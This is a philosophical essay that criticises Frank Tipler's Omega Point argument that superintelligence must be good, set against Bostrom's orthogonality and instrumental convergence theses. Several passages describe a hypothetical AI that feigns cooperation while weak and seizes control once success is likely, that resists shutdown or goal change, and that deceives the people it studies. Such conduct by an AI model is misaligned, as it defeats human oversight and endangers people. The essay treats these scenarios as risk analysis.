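# Frank Tipler's claim that superintelligence will be good, and the orthogonality thesis

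## Tipler's cosmology and the claim that physics guarantees a good outcome

Frank J. Tipler is an American mathematical physicist who argues that the laws of physics make superintelligent machines inevitable and that they will be good for humanity. Superintelligence means an intellect far more capable than any human in practically every field, and the Singularity is the rapid rise of machine intelligence to that level. Tipler's optimism conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012. It holds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. Bostrom's paper does not mention Tipler, so the comparison that follows is not a debate between them.

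Tipler took his doctorate in 1976 in global general relativity, the branch of Einstein's theory of gravity that deals with the shape of space and time as a whole. He published on black holes and closed universes, wrote *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) with the astrophysicist John Barrow, and became a professor at Tulane University in New Orleans. His specialty led him to the far future. In the preface to Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) he reasons that a physicist who studies the whole of space and time can hardly leave out the future, since the future makes up almost all of it. He has discussed intelligent machines in four main places:

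- *The Physics of Immortality*, a popular book, treats the human mind as a program running on the brain and has intelligent life take control of the universe.
- Tipler's *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* (2012), an article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, argues for exactly what its title announces.
- Tipler's *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge, predicts that machines will colonise space and have no cause for violence against people.
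- In an interview with the science writer John Horgan (2024), *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, Tipler outlines his proof and explains why AI does not worry him.

### The Omega Point

General relativity allows for universes that expand, stop, and then collapse into a final singularity, where their size shrinks to zero. Tipler calls a final singularity the Omega Point if life steers the universe into it and computing power grows without limit on the way. He told Horgan that the idea came from a 1979 paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson on how life might last forever in a universe that never stops expanding. Tipler wondered whether life could also last forever in one that collapses.

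A collapsing universe has only a finite time left on any ordinary clock, but Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, proposes a different clock, which ticks once each time light travels all the way round the universe. As the universe shrinks, the ticks come faster, and infinitely many of them can fit into a finite stretch of ordinary time, much as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never adds up to more than 1. A mind that sped up to match would have infinitely many thoughts before the end. It would also need unlimited energy, which Tipler argues the collapse would provide. The total energy of a closed universe (one with a finite volume and no edge) is zero. Gravitational energy counts as negative and falls towards minus infinity as the universe shrinks, so the positive energy available to life must rise without limit to balance it.

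All this works only if light can travel all the way round the universe. An event horizon is a boundary from beyond which no signal can ever reach a given observer, and a universe with event horizons at its end would split into regions that could never again exchange signals. In a universe without them, all regions stay in contact, and its end counts as a single point under a mathematical construction due to Roger Penrose.

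### From black holes to machines

Tipler claims that our universe must be like this, not just that it could be, and his argument begins with black holes. Under a rule of quantum mechanics called unitarity, the state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time, so no process destroys information. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes slowly evaporate, and argued that one that evaporated completely would destroy the information inside it. Tipler accepts both unitarity and Hawking's calculation. Black holes exist, and in a universe that expanded forever they would have time to evaporate completely. In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe*, Tipler calculates that if the expansion kept accelerating as it does today, a black hole would need more than about 10²⁵ times the mass of the Sun to avoid evaporating, which is more mass than the visible universe contains.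 He concludes that the universe must end before any black hole finishes evaporating, and that under general relativity it can end only in a final singularity.

Tipler next invokes the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of the universe (roughly, its microscopic disorder) never falls. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found an upper limit on the entropy a region can hold. Tipler argues that if there were event horizons near the end, that limit would take the form S ≤ constant × R², where S is the entropy of the universe and R its radius. In a collapse R goes to zero, so S would have to fall to zero too, which would break the second law. He concludes that there can be no event horizons and that the end must be a single point.

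Tipler's argument needs life because a collapse of that kind is extremely unlikely to happen by itself. Among all the ways a closed universe could start out, those that end without horizons have "measure zero", like the chance of a dart landing on one exact mathematical point. Tipler takes from Barrow the result that the collapse is chaotic, so tiny pushes have enormous effects. He takes from the mathematician James Yorke the result that a chaotic system is likely to reach a measure-zero state only if something intelligent adjusts its controls. He concludes that intelligent life must be there at the end, adjusting the collapse so that light can go round the universe first one way and then another, infinitely often. Tipler told Horgan that most of the computing happens when the whole universe is smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Nothing made of carbon could operate at that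 scale, so the intelligent life must be machines.

Tipler did not always call this a proof. In the 1994 preface he wrote of "straightforward deductions of the laws of physics", but later in the book he wrote "I do not even believe in the Omega Point" and said that only its theoretical beauty supported the theory. *Colonising the Galaxies*, a philosophical critique of the theory, emphasises that passage. Thirty years later, Tipler told Horgan that the book had merely explored what follows if life survives to the end of time. He said he could "now prove" the theory, and that the full mathematics was in a 2005 paper.

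The proof is by contradiction. Certain statements about black holes, entropy and endless expansion cannot all be true, and Tipler gives up endless expansion. Many physicists would sooner give up Hawking's claim that evaporation destroys information, as the astronomer Martin Rees told Tipler at a conference in Windsor Castle. Hawking reportedly came to agree with them, and Tipler's longer technical treatment, *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007), states that the argument "is valid even if he himself no longer believes it". Tipler recounts replying to Rees that every other way of getting the information back out needs new laws of physics, whereas his needs none. But Hawking's calculation treats gravity classically, and few physicists would trust that treatment for the last moments of a black hole's life, so known physics does not settle the case for Tipler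 either. The step that brings in life is also odd. If the second law would fail unless engineers intervened at the end of time, it is more natural to suspect that an earlier premise is wrong than to conclude that the engineers will intervene.

In *The Singularity* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers replied to Tipler's article and the other commentaries on his own paper. He says he lacks the expertise to judge the physics, but he expects most physicists to question the claims that black hole evaporation violates unitarity, that the universe must collapse, and that a universe with an initial or final singularity must be closed. He points out that Tipler's conclusion would not follow even if these claims were true. Some natural form of life not based on carbon might steer the collapse as well as any AI. Tipler's argument also doesn't rule out that an AI at or below human level could do it,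 in which case physics would not require superintelligence.

Tipler's partial answer is that steering the collapse takes infinitely many separate manipulations of a system whose complexity grows without limit, so whoever steers it must store and process unlimited information. This brings the requirement closer to superior intelligence, though it is unclear whether endless memory and speed amount to that. It also doesn't establish when such intelligence must appear. The collapse is many billions of years away, and a slow rise in machine intelligence over the next billion years would satisfy the physics as well as a sudden one this century. When Tipler predicts human-level AI within decades, as in the Edge essay, he is extrapolating from the growing power of computers, not from the Omega Point.

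### The evidence on cosmic expansion

Tipler's theory also requires the universe to collapse, but astronomers have known since 1998 that its expansion is speeding up. They call the unknown cause dark energy. The simplest candidate is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never changes. Tipler had expected a period of acceleration but had put it in the contracting phase, an error he described to Horgan as "the worst mistake of my life". He concedes that if the acceleration goes on forever, intelligent life will die out and his theory is false.

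Tipler's answer is that our descendants will stop the acceleration. On his account, the surplus of matter over antimatter keeps the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, slightly above its lowest energy, and the difference is the dark energy. He expects future civilisations to get energy by running the creation of matter in reverse, which would convert all of the matter's mass into energy, whereas fusion in the Sun converts only 0.7% of the mass of hydrogen. As they use up the matter, the dark energy disappears and the universe collapses. One civilisation cannot do this alone, because the acceleration stops it from ever travelling beyond about 10 billion light years. Tipler therefore infers that other intelligent species exist, roughly one to each region of that size, and that they will all do the same, even though they are too far apart to communicate.

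Measurements from 2025 and 2026 give a collapse little support. A team at Yonsei University in Seoul suggested in 2025 that the expansion was not accelerating, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) treats this as a false alarm. Physicists disagree more about whether dark energy changes with time. In 2025 a map of 14 million galaxies, combined with data from supernovas and the afterglow of the Big Bang, departed from a cosmological constant by 4.2 sigma, short of the 5 sigma physicists require to announce a discovery. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that better supernova data have since cut this to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. They equate the lower figure to odds of about 5 to 1 and judge the case "Not Proven". Other results also hint at a change. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*,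 describes a new catalogue that points to one, and Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit the leading theory. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a future collapse as a "remote possibility", but fading dark energy would not be enough to cause one. In the changing model that Lahav and Shah plot, the universe still expands forever, only more slowly. A collapse would also require a closed universe or a negative cosmological constant, and the data favour neither.

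Tipler can say that nobody sees a collapse coming because nobody has started burning the matter yet. That is consistent, but it means that present measurements of the expansion cannot support him either, so his case rests entirely on the argument about black holes. He has one experiment under way, using an apparatus he built with money from the investor Peter Thiel. It tests whether the cosmic background radiation consists mainly of a field tied to the weak nuclear force, rather than of ordinary light as in standard theory. He told Horgan that the signal looks good. If he is right, the result would support his account of where matter came from, but it would be very weak evidence about whether anyone will one day destroy it all.

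### Survival and good treatment

Even if the physics is right, Tipler draws three conclusions in the abstract of his 2012 article that each need their own support, though he presents them together. They are that the Singularity will happen, that it is good because "only if it occurs can life of any sort survive", and that the machines will not destroy humanity. The gaps that Chalmers found affect the claim that superintelligence will exist. The claim that it is good depends on the value judgement that the survival of some form of life is good, which most people would probably accept. Neither claim implies that people will be treated well, because "life of any sort" includes life that has no use for people.

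Omega Points could differ in just this respect. In one, a single benevolent mind brings back everyone who ever lived and gives them paradise. In another, a vast program whose only purpose is to keep running controls the universe. In a third, rival minds fight and evolve forever without settling anything. All of them could process unlimited information, and all would have the same reason to prevent event horizons, because they would die otherwise. Nothing in the physics favors one of these outcomes over the others, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, nothing about intelligence does either.

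Machines that wiped out humanity this century would still have billions of years to spread through space and steer the universe's collapse, so human extinction would not violate any law that Tipler cites.

Tipler's own account of how this outcome is reached is not reassuring. He compares intelligent life in the long run to "a horde of locusts, devouring all matter in its domain", planets and stars included, and says that no government could limit this without dooming life to extinction. The plan for stopping the acceleration requires destroying ordinary matter everywhere, which is what human bodies are made of. He writes in the same paper that we do not know whether our machine descendants will be "good or bad by our standards". Yet he also asks there, adapting St Paul, "If the laws of physics be for us, who can be against us?", a line he used again in 2012. In the 2007 argument, "us" can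 only mean intelligent life in general, but a reader who is worried about AI will take it to mean human beings.

Tipler has other reasons for thinking that humans will be safe, including that scientific honesty commits any rational mind to an ethics and that future machines could resurrect the dead. These arguments concern what machines will value or choose, and they have to be justified independently of his cosmology.

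In the discussion under lukeprog's LessWrong post *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* (2012), a commenter defending Tipler tries to derive ethics directly from the cosmology. The commenter argues that since the laws of physics require life to reach the Omega Point, "existence itself selects which ethics is correct". Individuals and groups can go rogue, the commenter allows, but things can only get so bad, because life as a whole cannot choose to wipe itself out.

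On Tipler's view, physics would select whatever conduct gets some kind of life to the end of the universe. Humanity is only one group within life as a whole, so machines that exterminated us and went on to survive could still pass this test. Tipler's requirement that every region of the universe have its own intelligent species does not protect us either, because he counts the machines as our descendants. A program whose only goal is to keep running would pass as well as a benevolent mind would. It is also unclear why passing should make an ethics correct. If our history does lead to the Omega Point, then every part of it has passed, including the wars, the plagues and the extinction of nearly every species that has ever lived, so the test gives a machine no reason to spare anyone.

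## The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that nobody should count on intelligence to lead a machine to treat people well. So if physics does not settle what superintelligent machines will want, even a mind clever enough to steer a collapsing universe might not treat people well.

He starts by imagining a space of all possible minds. Human minds form a tight cluster in it, because human brains are so alike. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in this space, though they seem very different to us. Even an intelligent alien would probably share some of our motives, such as avoiding injury, since it too would have evolved. An AI need not share any of these motives. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island, to make as many paperclips as possible, or to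 calculate the digits of pi.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom states the thesis this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, so a position on one does not fix the position on the other.

Bostrom claims only that "more or less" any level of intelligence and any goal can be combined, which allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal must also shape an agent's decisions before it counts as that agent's goal, which may take some processing power. And a mind that can rewrite itself and badly wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom called these constraints "weak" in 2012. The blog post *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) objects that they rule out an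 indefinitely large range of combinations, and points out that Bostrom's 2014 book no longer uses the word. The complaint is fair, but the exceptions don't help Tipler, because they exclude goals that are too complicated for a mind to hold or that destroy its intelligence, and indifference to people is not such a goal.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it might be hard to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects humans. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of defending the claim about possibility and then relying on a stronger claim about probability. That criticism matters for estimating the danger, but the claim about possibility is enough to answer Tipler, who says that a good outcome is inevitable. If a superintelligence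 with terrible goals is possible, intelligence alone cannot guarantee a good outcome.

### Intelligence, rationality and motivation

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Many philosophers use "rational" in a more demanding sense, which also requires wanting sensible things. Bostrom illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, even though he will suffer as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be brilliant at planning. For example, he might find the best surgeon for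 a needlessly painful operation and negotiate an excellent price.

Bostrom prefers the thin sense because he wants to predict what machines will do. A machine that is very good at planning for a foolish goal can greatly change the world, whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that your house is on fire makes you leave only if you also want to avoid being burned. If the same goes for moral beliefs, a machine could know everything about right and wrong without acting on any of it. Philosophers still argue about Hume's view, so Bostrom offers three ways for the thesis to hold without it. An agent might have desires strong enough to override any motivation that its beliefs supply. It might become extremely intelligent without forming the beliefs that would motivate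 it. Or its design might be so different from ours that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires but still pursues whatever goal its builders gave it. The first is the easiest to accept, since people often do things they sincerely believe are wrong.

### Armstrong's defence

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. For instance, an agent might want to prove a mathematical statement defined by how intelligent it would be if it were more intelligent than it is. He therefore defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, except goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complicated for any agent to use.

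The theoretical case for the orthogonality thesis is simple. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises its reward signal, and it works equally well for any reward. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment. He imagines that something with AIXI's powers wants to achieve a given goal in our world and designs a machine to do it. If the design would work, the machine is physically possible, even though nothing with AIXI's powers could exist to design it.

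Anyone who denies this must say that there is some goal G that no efficient machine could ever pursue. It follows that no training or evolution could produce such a machine, and that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every reason to build one would fail. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe. He makes a slightly weaker claim about the AIs that people could really build, which is that high intelligence puts very little constraint on their goals. Humans already include saints, serial killers and people who eat parts of themselves, and he expects that an AI could have any goal that a human has ever had.

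The AIXI example assumes that intelligence is only a matter of means, since AIXI never questions its reward, and an opponent could object to that assumption. But the machine that pursues G would still outplan everyone who tried to stop it, so it would be just as dangerous if we refused to call it intelligent.

### The moral realist objection

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist might hope that a superintelligence would discover these truths and follow them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, shows that this hope needs three premises, all of which philosophers dispute:

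1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a machine whose only goal was paperclips would abandon that goal once it became intelligent enough.

Bostrom replies to the second premise. Even if moral facts exist and anyone who fully grasped them would be moved by them, an agent might plan perfectly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them, just as someone with no ear for music could master acoustics.

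The realist can answer that discovering moral facts requires no special faculty. Nobody sees or touches mathematical facts either, but people discover them by reasoning, and a superintelligence would have to be very good at mathematics. If people also discover moral facts through general reasoning, it would be odd for a machine that reasons better than any human about everything else to fail only at morality.

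The trouble with this answer is that reasoning mostly works by finding mistakes, and bad goals need not involve any. Parfit's man has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar, and his preferences don't contradict each other. A machine that counts sand could be just as consistent. The realist must therefore say that intelligence brings direct insight into what is worth wanting. Maybe it does, but the comparison with mathematics doesn't show it. The second and third premises are also in tension. If understanding morality includes being moved by it, a machine that isn't moved has not understood it, and we can no longer assume that intelligence alone brings understanding. If understanding morality doesn't include being moved by it, a machine may understand it and still not care.

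Even if the objection succeeded, it would not necessarily save us. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book about what would follow if morality required maximising pleasure. A superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best design for this, so it would kill us. A realist who wants to be reassured needs a fourth premise, that the true morality favours human survival.

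Tipler's 2012 article responded to a 2010 paper in which Chalmers sets out both sides of this dispute. One view, which he draws from Hume, is that a system can have arbitrary values however intelligent and rational it is. The other, drawn from Immanuel Kant, is that some values are more rational than others and a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant is right, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, the Singularity would also be a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. He warns that Kant's kind of rationality may have morality built into it, in which case an intelligent system need not be rational in that sense. He also says that designers can certainly build some systems that keep goals separate from reasoning, but that it isn't obvious that every AI, or the human mind, works this way.

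Tipler sides with Kant in this dispute, since he claims that science has an ethics built in. One case in the 2010 paper is awkward for his view. Chalmers writes that if a superintelligence valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) criticize how the orthogonality thesis is used in the standard argument for AI risk. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, like ours but greater, and in the second it means skill in reaching a given goal. If so,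 the conclusion doesn't follow.

A program that can reason only about the chessboard is no threat to anyone. To become dangerous, it has to reason about things outside the game and work out, for example, that it cannot win if somebody switches it off. If it can do that, it is unclear why it could not also consider whether winning is worthwhile. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI assume that it could work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon write that the line between these two conclusions "seems to be arbitrary".

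Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider every thought on their list but might not accept them. It would have to judge any new goal by its present one, which is the only standard it has. A paperclip maximiser considering a switch to preserving ecosystems would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, and that is usually its current one. He describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

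Häggström admits that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of this kind, which the Moral Realism Tall Order denies. The charge about two senses of intelligence therefore depends on the realist's premises. To change its goal for the better, the machine needs the ability to reflect on it, a standard that does not come from the goal itself, and a reason to care about that standard.

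Humans do revise their goals, as Müller and Cannon point out. Häggström suspects that this is because we don't know clearly what our goals are. An AI might be just as unclear about its goals, and then reflection could change its values a good deal. He reports Armstrong's suggestion that a mind's goals might drift towards one of several stable end points. In that case the outcome would depend on the goals the mind started with, and greater intelligence would not make every mind end up good.

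*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks the thesis more directly, calling the paperclip story "highly unrealistic" because it completely separates intelligence from values. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. That seems right about animals, but these values serve the organism that has them and can be bad for others, as they are in the many clever predators that have evolved. Bostrom's thesis also covers machines that did not evolve.

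### Instrumental convergence

A machine that only wants digits of pi may sound harmless. Bostrom's second thesis explains why it might not be. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with its final goals. The instrumental convergence thesis says that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five:

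- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists in the future can work on its goal then. Software that can copy itself may care little about any one copy.
- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them. It might still change them in some cases, for instance to become a partner that others can trust.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning usually leads to better decisions, though it has costs. The sea squirt digests part of its own brain once it has found a rock to settle on.
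- **Technological perfection.** Better technology gets more of what the agent wants out of the same materials.
- **Resource acquisition.** With good enough technology, an agent can turn matter and energy to almost any purpose.

A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would never finish, because the digits never run out. More computers would let it calculate more digits, but computers take matter and energy, some of which people are using. People might also switch the machine off or give it a different goal, and either would mean fewer digits. While it is weak, its best plan may be to cooperate and be useful. But suppose that seizing control would yield a million times as many digits as cooperating, and that a failed attempt would yield none. If the machine simply maximises the expected number of digits, it would choose an attempt over permanent cooperation once the chance of success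 exceeded one in a million. It would do better still to wait until success was nearly certain. Bostrom concludes that this kind of good behaviour does not guarantee good behaviour later, because it lasts only as long as it serves the goal.

Even a modest goal can lead a machine to use a lot of resources. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using more to check that it had counted correctly, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about. Bostrom makes more cautious claims about agents with rivals of similar power. They may find that expansion is not worth the resources it takes, and he says we do not yet understand their strategic situation well.

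### Do most goals lead to a search for power?

Philosophers have recently closely examined the inference from "power would be useful" to "the machine will seize it". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the instrumental convergence thesis into separate claims. It is easy to accept that certain things would help with many goals, but harder to show that agents will pursue those things, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

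This is a good objection to any easy inference from usefulness to disaster. It matters less for the pi machine, which is designed to have no goal except computing digits. Neither of Bostrom's theses establishes whether real AIs will be anything like that machine.

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a model in which an agent moves between states that carry different rewards. If the agent shuts down, it stays in a single state forever, but if it enters a room, it has several states to choose from. If you shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, entering the room is the best choice at least as often as shutting down, and usually more often. In this sense, most goals give the agent reason to stay switched on.

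Thorstad responds by imagining Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state and is big enough, the same mathematics implies that most goals favour going there. Then either the danger has an easy solution, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour. Thorstad adds that someone who helps an old lady across the street is not lucky to have avoided a life of crime just because there are many more crimes than kindnesses, since what matters is how the person came to have those values.

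Tipler is right that we can't learn what AIs will probably want by counting possible goals. But he expects a superintelligence whose training and capacity for moral learning are both imperfect to conclude reliably that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That is plausible only if its training makes it care about what it learns. Its safety would then come from the people who trained it well, which is not what Tipler promises.

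Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis. He imagines an agent whose goals are unknown and compares its options by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to take it. Survival usually counts as more power in this sense, because a living agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

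In real choices, one option rarely gives simply more power than another. Suppose that there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally will take the first option. An agent that wants only one outcome will take the second, because a 1/4 chance of getting it is better than 1/9. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options could predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

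The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that random goals produce only biases towards certain choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that we can derive the direction of the incentive without assuming how goals are distributed, but concedes that knowing the direction without the size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Gallow also doubts that disempowering people would keep an agent's options open, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Moreover, one agent can gain power without others losing any. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with any suggestion, so each has complete control over the toppings. But when agents want different things and refuse to give way, one agent's gain is usually at least partly another's loss.

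Tarsney's argument is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Most agents that maximise expected value would be tempted to seek such power, unless they already expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a great deal by trying. The argument is much less useful when many agents compete and none can hope for that much control. Tipler expects intelligent life to end up controlling the whole universe, which is about as much power as an agent could seek.

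## Tipler's argument that rationality contains an ethics

Tipler thinks people would be safe even if machines controlled the universe, because he believes nothing can be intelligent without having a certain morality. In the abstract of his 2012 article, he claims to find "an ethical system built into science and rationality itself", which will stop AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so". He adds that this makes the distinction between facts and values "nonsense".

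He takes the ethics from a speech on scientific honesty by the physicist Richard Feynman. The abstract gives only his conclusions, but the pseudonymous writer Gwern quoted the main steps from the article in the discussion under lukeprog's LessWrong post. Together they give this argument:

1. Feynman's account of scientific honesty consists of moral imperatives.
2. It describes rational thought in general as well as science.
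3. So any AI with human-level intelligence must contain this ethics.
4. Destroying other rational beings would make the honesty that Feynman requires impossible.
5. So AIs could not destroy humanity, even if they wished to.

Chalmers replied to the physics in Tipler's article but not to this argument. In *Introduction*, the guest editor's essay for the same journal issue, Awret (2012) also sees a "Kantian element" in Tipler's view. Awret finds a similar link between morality and reason in AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed self-rewriting programs, and says the link would hold even if those programs decided to rid the planet of sentient biological life. Tipler's conclusion therefore requires that the values that come with reason protect people.

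### What Feynman asked of scientists

Feynman (1974), in *Cargo Cult Science*, describes South Sea islanders who had seen aircraft bring goods during the war and wanted them to come back. They built runways, lit fires along them, and put a man in a hut with wooden headphones on his head, but no planes landed. Feynman thought that a lot of research similarly had the form of science but lacked "a kind of utter honesty". He wanted scientists to report everything that might make their results invalid, and to publish a test of a theory whichever way it came out. He also wanted them to avoid statements that were true but misleading, such as an advertisement's claim that Wesson Oil doesn't soak through food, which is true of every oil at some temperatures and of none at others.

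Tipler put Feynman's commands in bold and called them moral imperatives, but a sentence with "must" in it need not be moral. "You must check your errors" can mean that you will end up with false beliefs if you don't. Kant called rules like this hypothetical imperatives because they apply only to people who have the relevant goal, whereas a moral duty is supposed to apply whatever your goals are. Gwern compares Tipler's argument to noticing that rational people look both ways before crossing the street, and then promoting this to a universal ethical principle that future AIs will obey. Looking both ways is useful to anyone who wants to cross safely, including a bank robber running from the police.

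Most of Feynman's rules are like the rule about crossing the street. He says that other experimenters will repeat your work, that nature will agree or disagree with your theory, and that careless scientists don't earn good reputations. One of his examples is Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, which was slightly too low because Millikan used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. Later physicists who got a much higher number looked for a reason to reject it, and they looked less hard when their number was close to Millikan's, so the accepted value rose gradually over many experiments instead of jumping to the right one. They would have found the right value sooner if they had followed Feynman's rules, and a machine designing a weapon would have the same reason to follow them.

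Tipler is right that science depends on values in the sense that a scientist has to care about getting things right. Some philosophers think this alone refutes a sharp division between facts and values. But caring about accurate beliefs is very different from caring about people, and you can't derive the second from the first just by calling both values.

Feynman kept the more obviously moral parts of his advice separate from the rest. He thought scientists should not fool the public, but called this "not essential to the science". He declined to discuss cheating on your wife, which he left to "you and your rabbi". Tipler claims that an ethics for all the actions of all rational beings follows from what he calls the Feynman axioms. But Feynman's rules were for people acting as scientists, so premise 2 needs its own argument. In the passage Gwern quotes, Tipler says only that "a moment's thought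 will convince the reader".

### Honesty with yourself and with others

Feynman's first principle is that you must not fool yourself. After that, he says, it is easy not to fool other scientists, because "you just have to be honest in a conventional way". Not fooling yourself is separate from not fooling others, and only the first is plausibly necessary for intelligence. Even a liar needs accurate beliefs, since someone who sells shares in a worthless gold mine will lose his own savings if he comes to believe his story and invests them in it.

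The experiment Feynman praises most shows how far apart the two can be. In 1937 a researcher named Young tried to teach rats to go to the third door along from wherever he let them in. They kept going back to the door where they had last found food. To find out how they recognised it, Young repainted the doors to look the same, used chemicals to change the smell, and covered the corridor to hide the lights. The rats could still tell. Eventually he discovered that they were listening to the sound of the floor under their feet, so he laid the corridor in sand, and at last he "was able to fool the rats". He managed this because he had been extremely careful not to fool himself, and Feynman thought the experiment was first-rate science.

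Tipler could reply that rats are not rational beings, so nobody owes them honesty. But Young's need for accurate results doesn't determine whom he owes honesty to. He would have needed the same precautions to fool people, and psychologists often deceive the people they study. A superintelligence could study us just as carefully while deceiving us.

For premise 3, Tipler argues that a computer program is nothing "but a series of imperative sentences". Gwern answers that a program can also be a mathematical function or a proof in logic. Another commenter, torekp, points out that it might be one of those and a series of imperatives too. That is fair, but it doesn't help Tipler, because an imperative such as "add one to this number" has no moral content, and some programs, such as computer viruses, are harmful.

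Gwern also challenges Tipler to find the morality in the equation for AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises whatever reward it gets. The commenter Will_Newsome objects that AIXI is not an AI in the relevant sense, since nobody has built one, and that it might do nothing except destroy itself. So Tipler could reasonably refuse to count it. He can't refuse to count scientists, and Armstrong notes that their ethics have been "all over the map". Armstrong's examples run from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and they include a few who did real evil:

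- Philipp Lenard won a Nobel Prize in physics and later became a prominent Nazi.
- Shirō Ishii ran a Japanese biological warfare unit that killed prisoners in experiments.
- Ted Kaczynski was a mathematician who killed people with letter bombs.

Tipler claims that intelligence rules out cruelty, so even a handful of cases where the two occur together is a serious problem for his claim. These cases are too few to show how often that happens.

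### From honesty to survival

Suppose every intelligent machine did have a duty to be honest. According to premise 4, killing rational beings would make honesty impossible. Killing someone does make it impossible to be honest with them, but it also makes it impossible to lie to them. A duty of honesty requires you not to deceive the people you deal with, but it doesn't require you to make sure there are always people to deal with, just as a duty to keep your promises doesn't require you to make any.

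Gwern uses the premise to argue against Tipler. If honesty needs other beings, it can't be the basis of an ethics for every rational being, because a rational being might be alone, like someone stranded on an island who can still check their own arithmetic.

Even if rational beings need partners, it is unclear why AIs would need us, since they could check each other's work. In the Edge essay, Tipler predicts that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back", and he clearly expects their science to do well after they leave. If they can do without honest conversation with us then, they could also do without it if we were dead.

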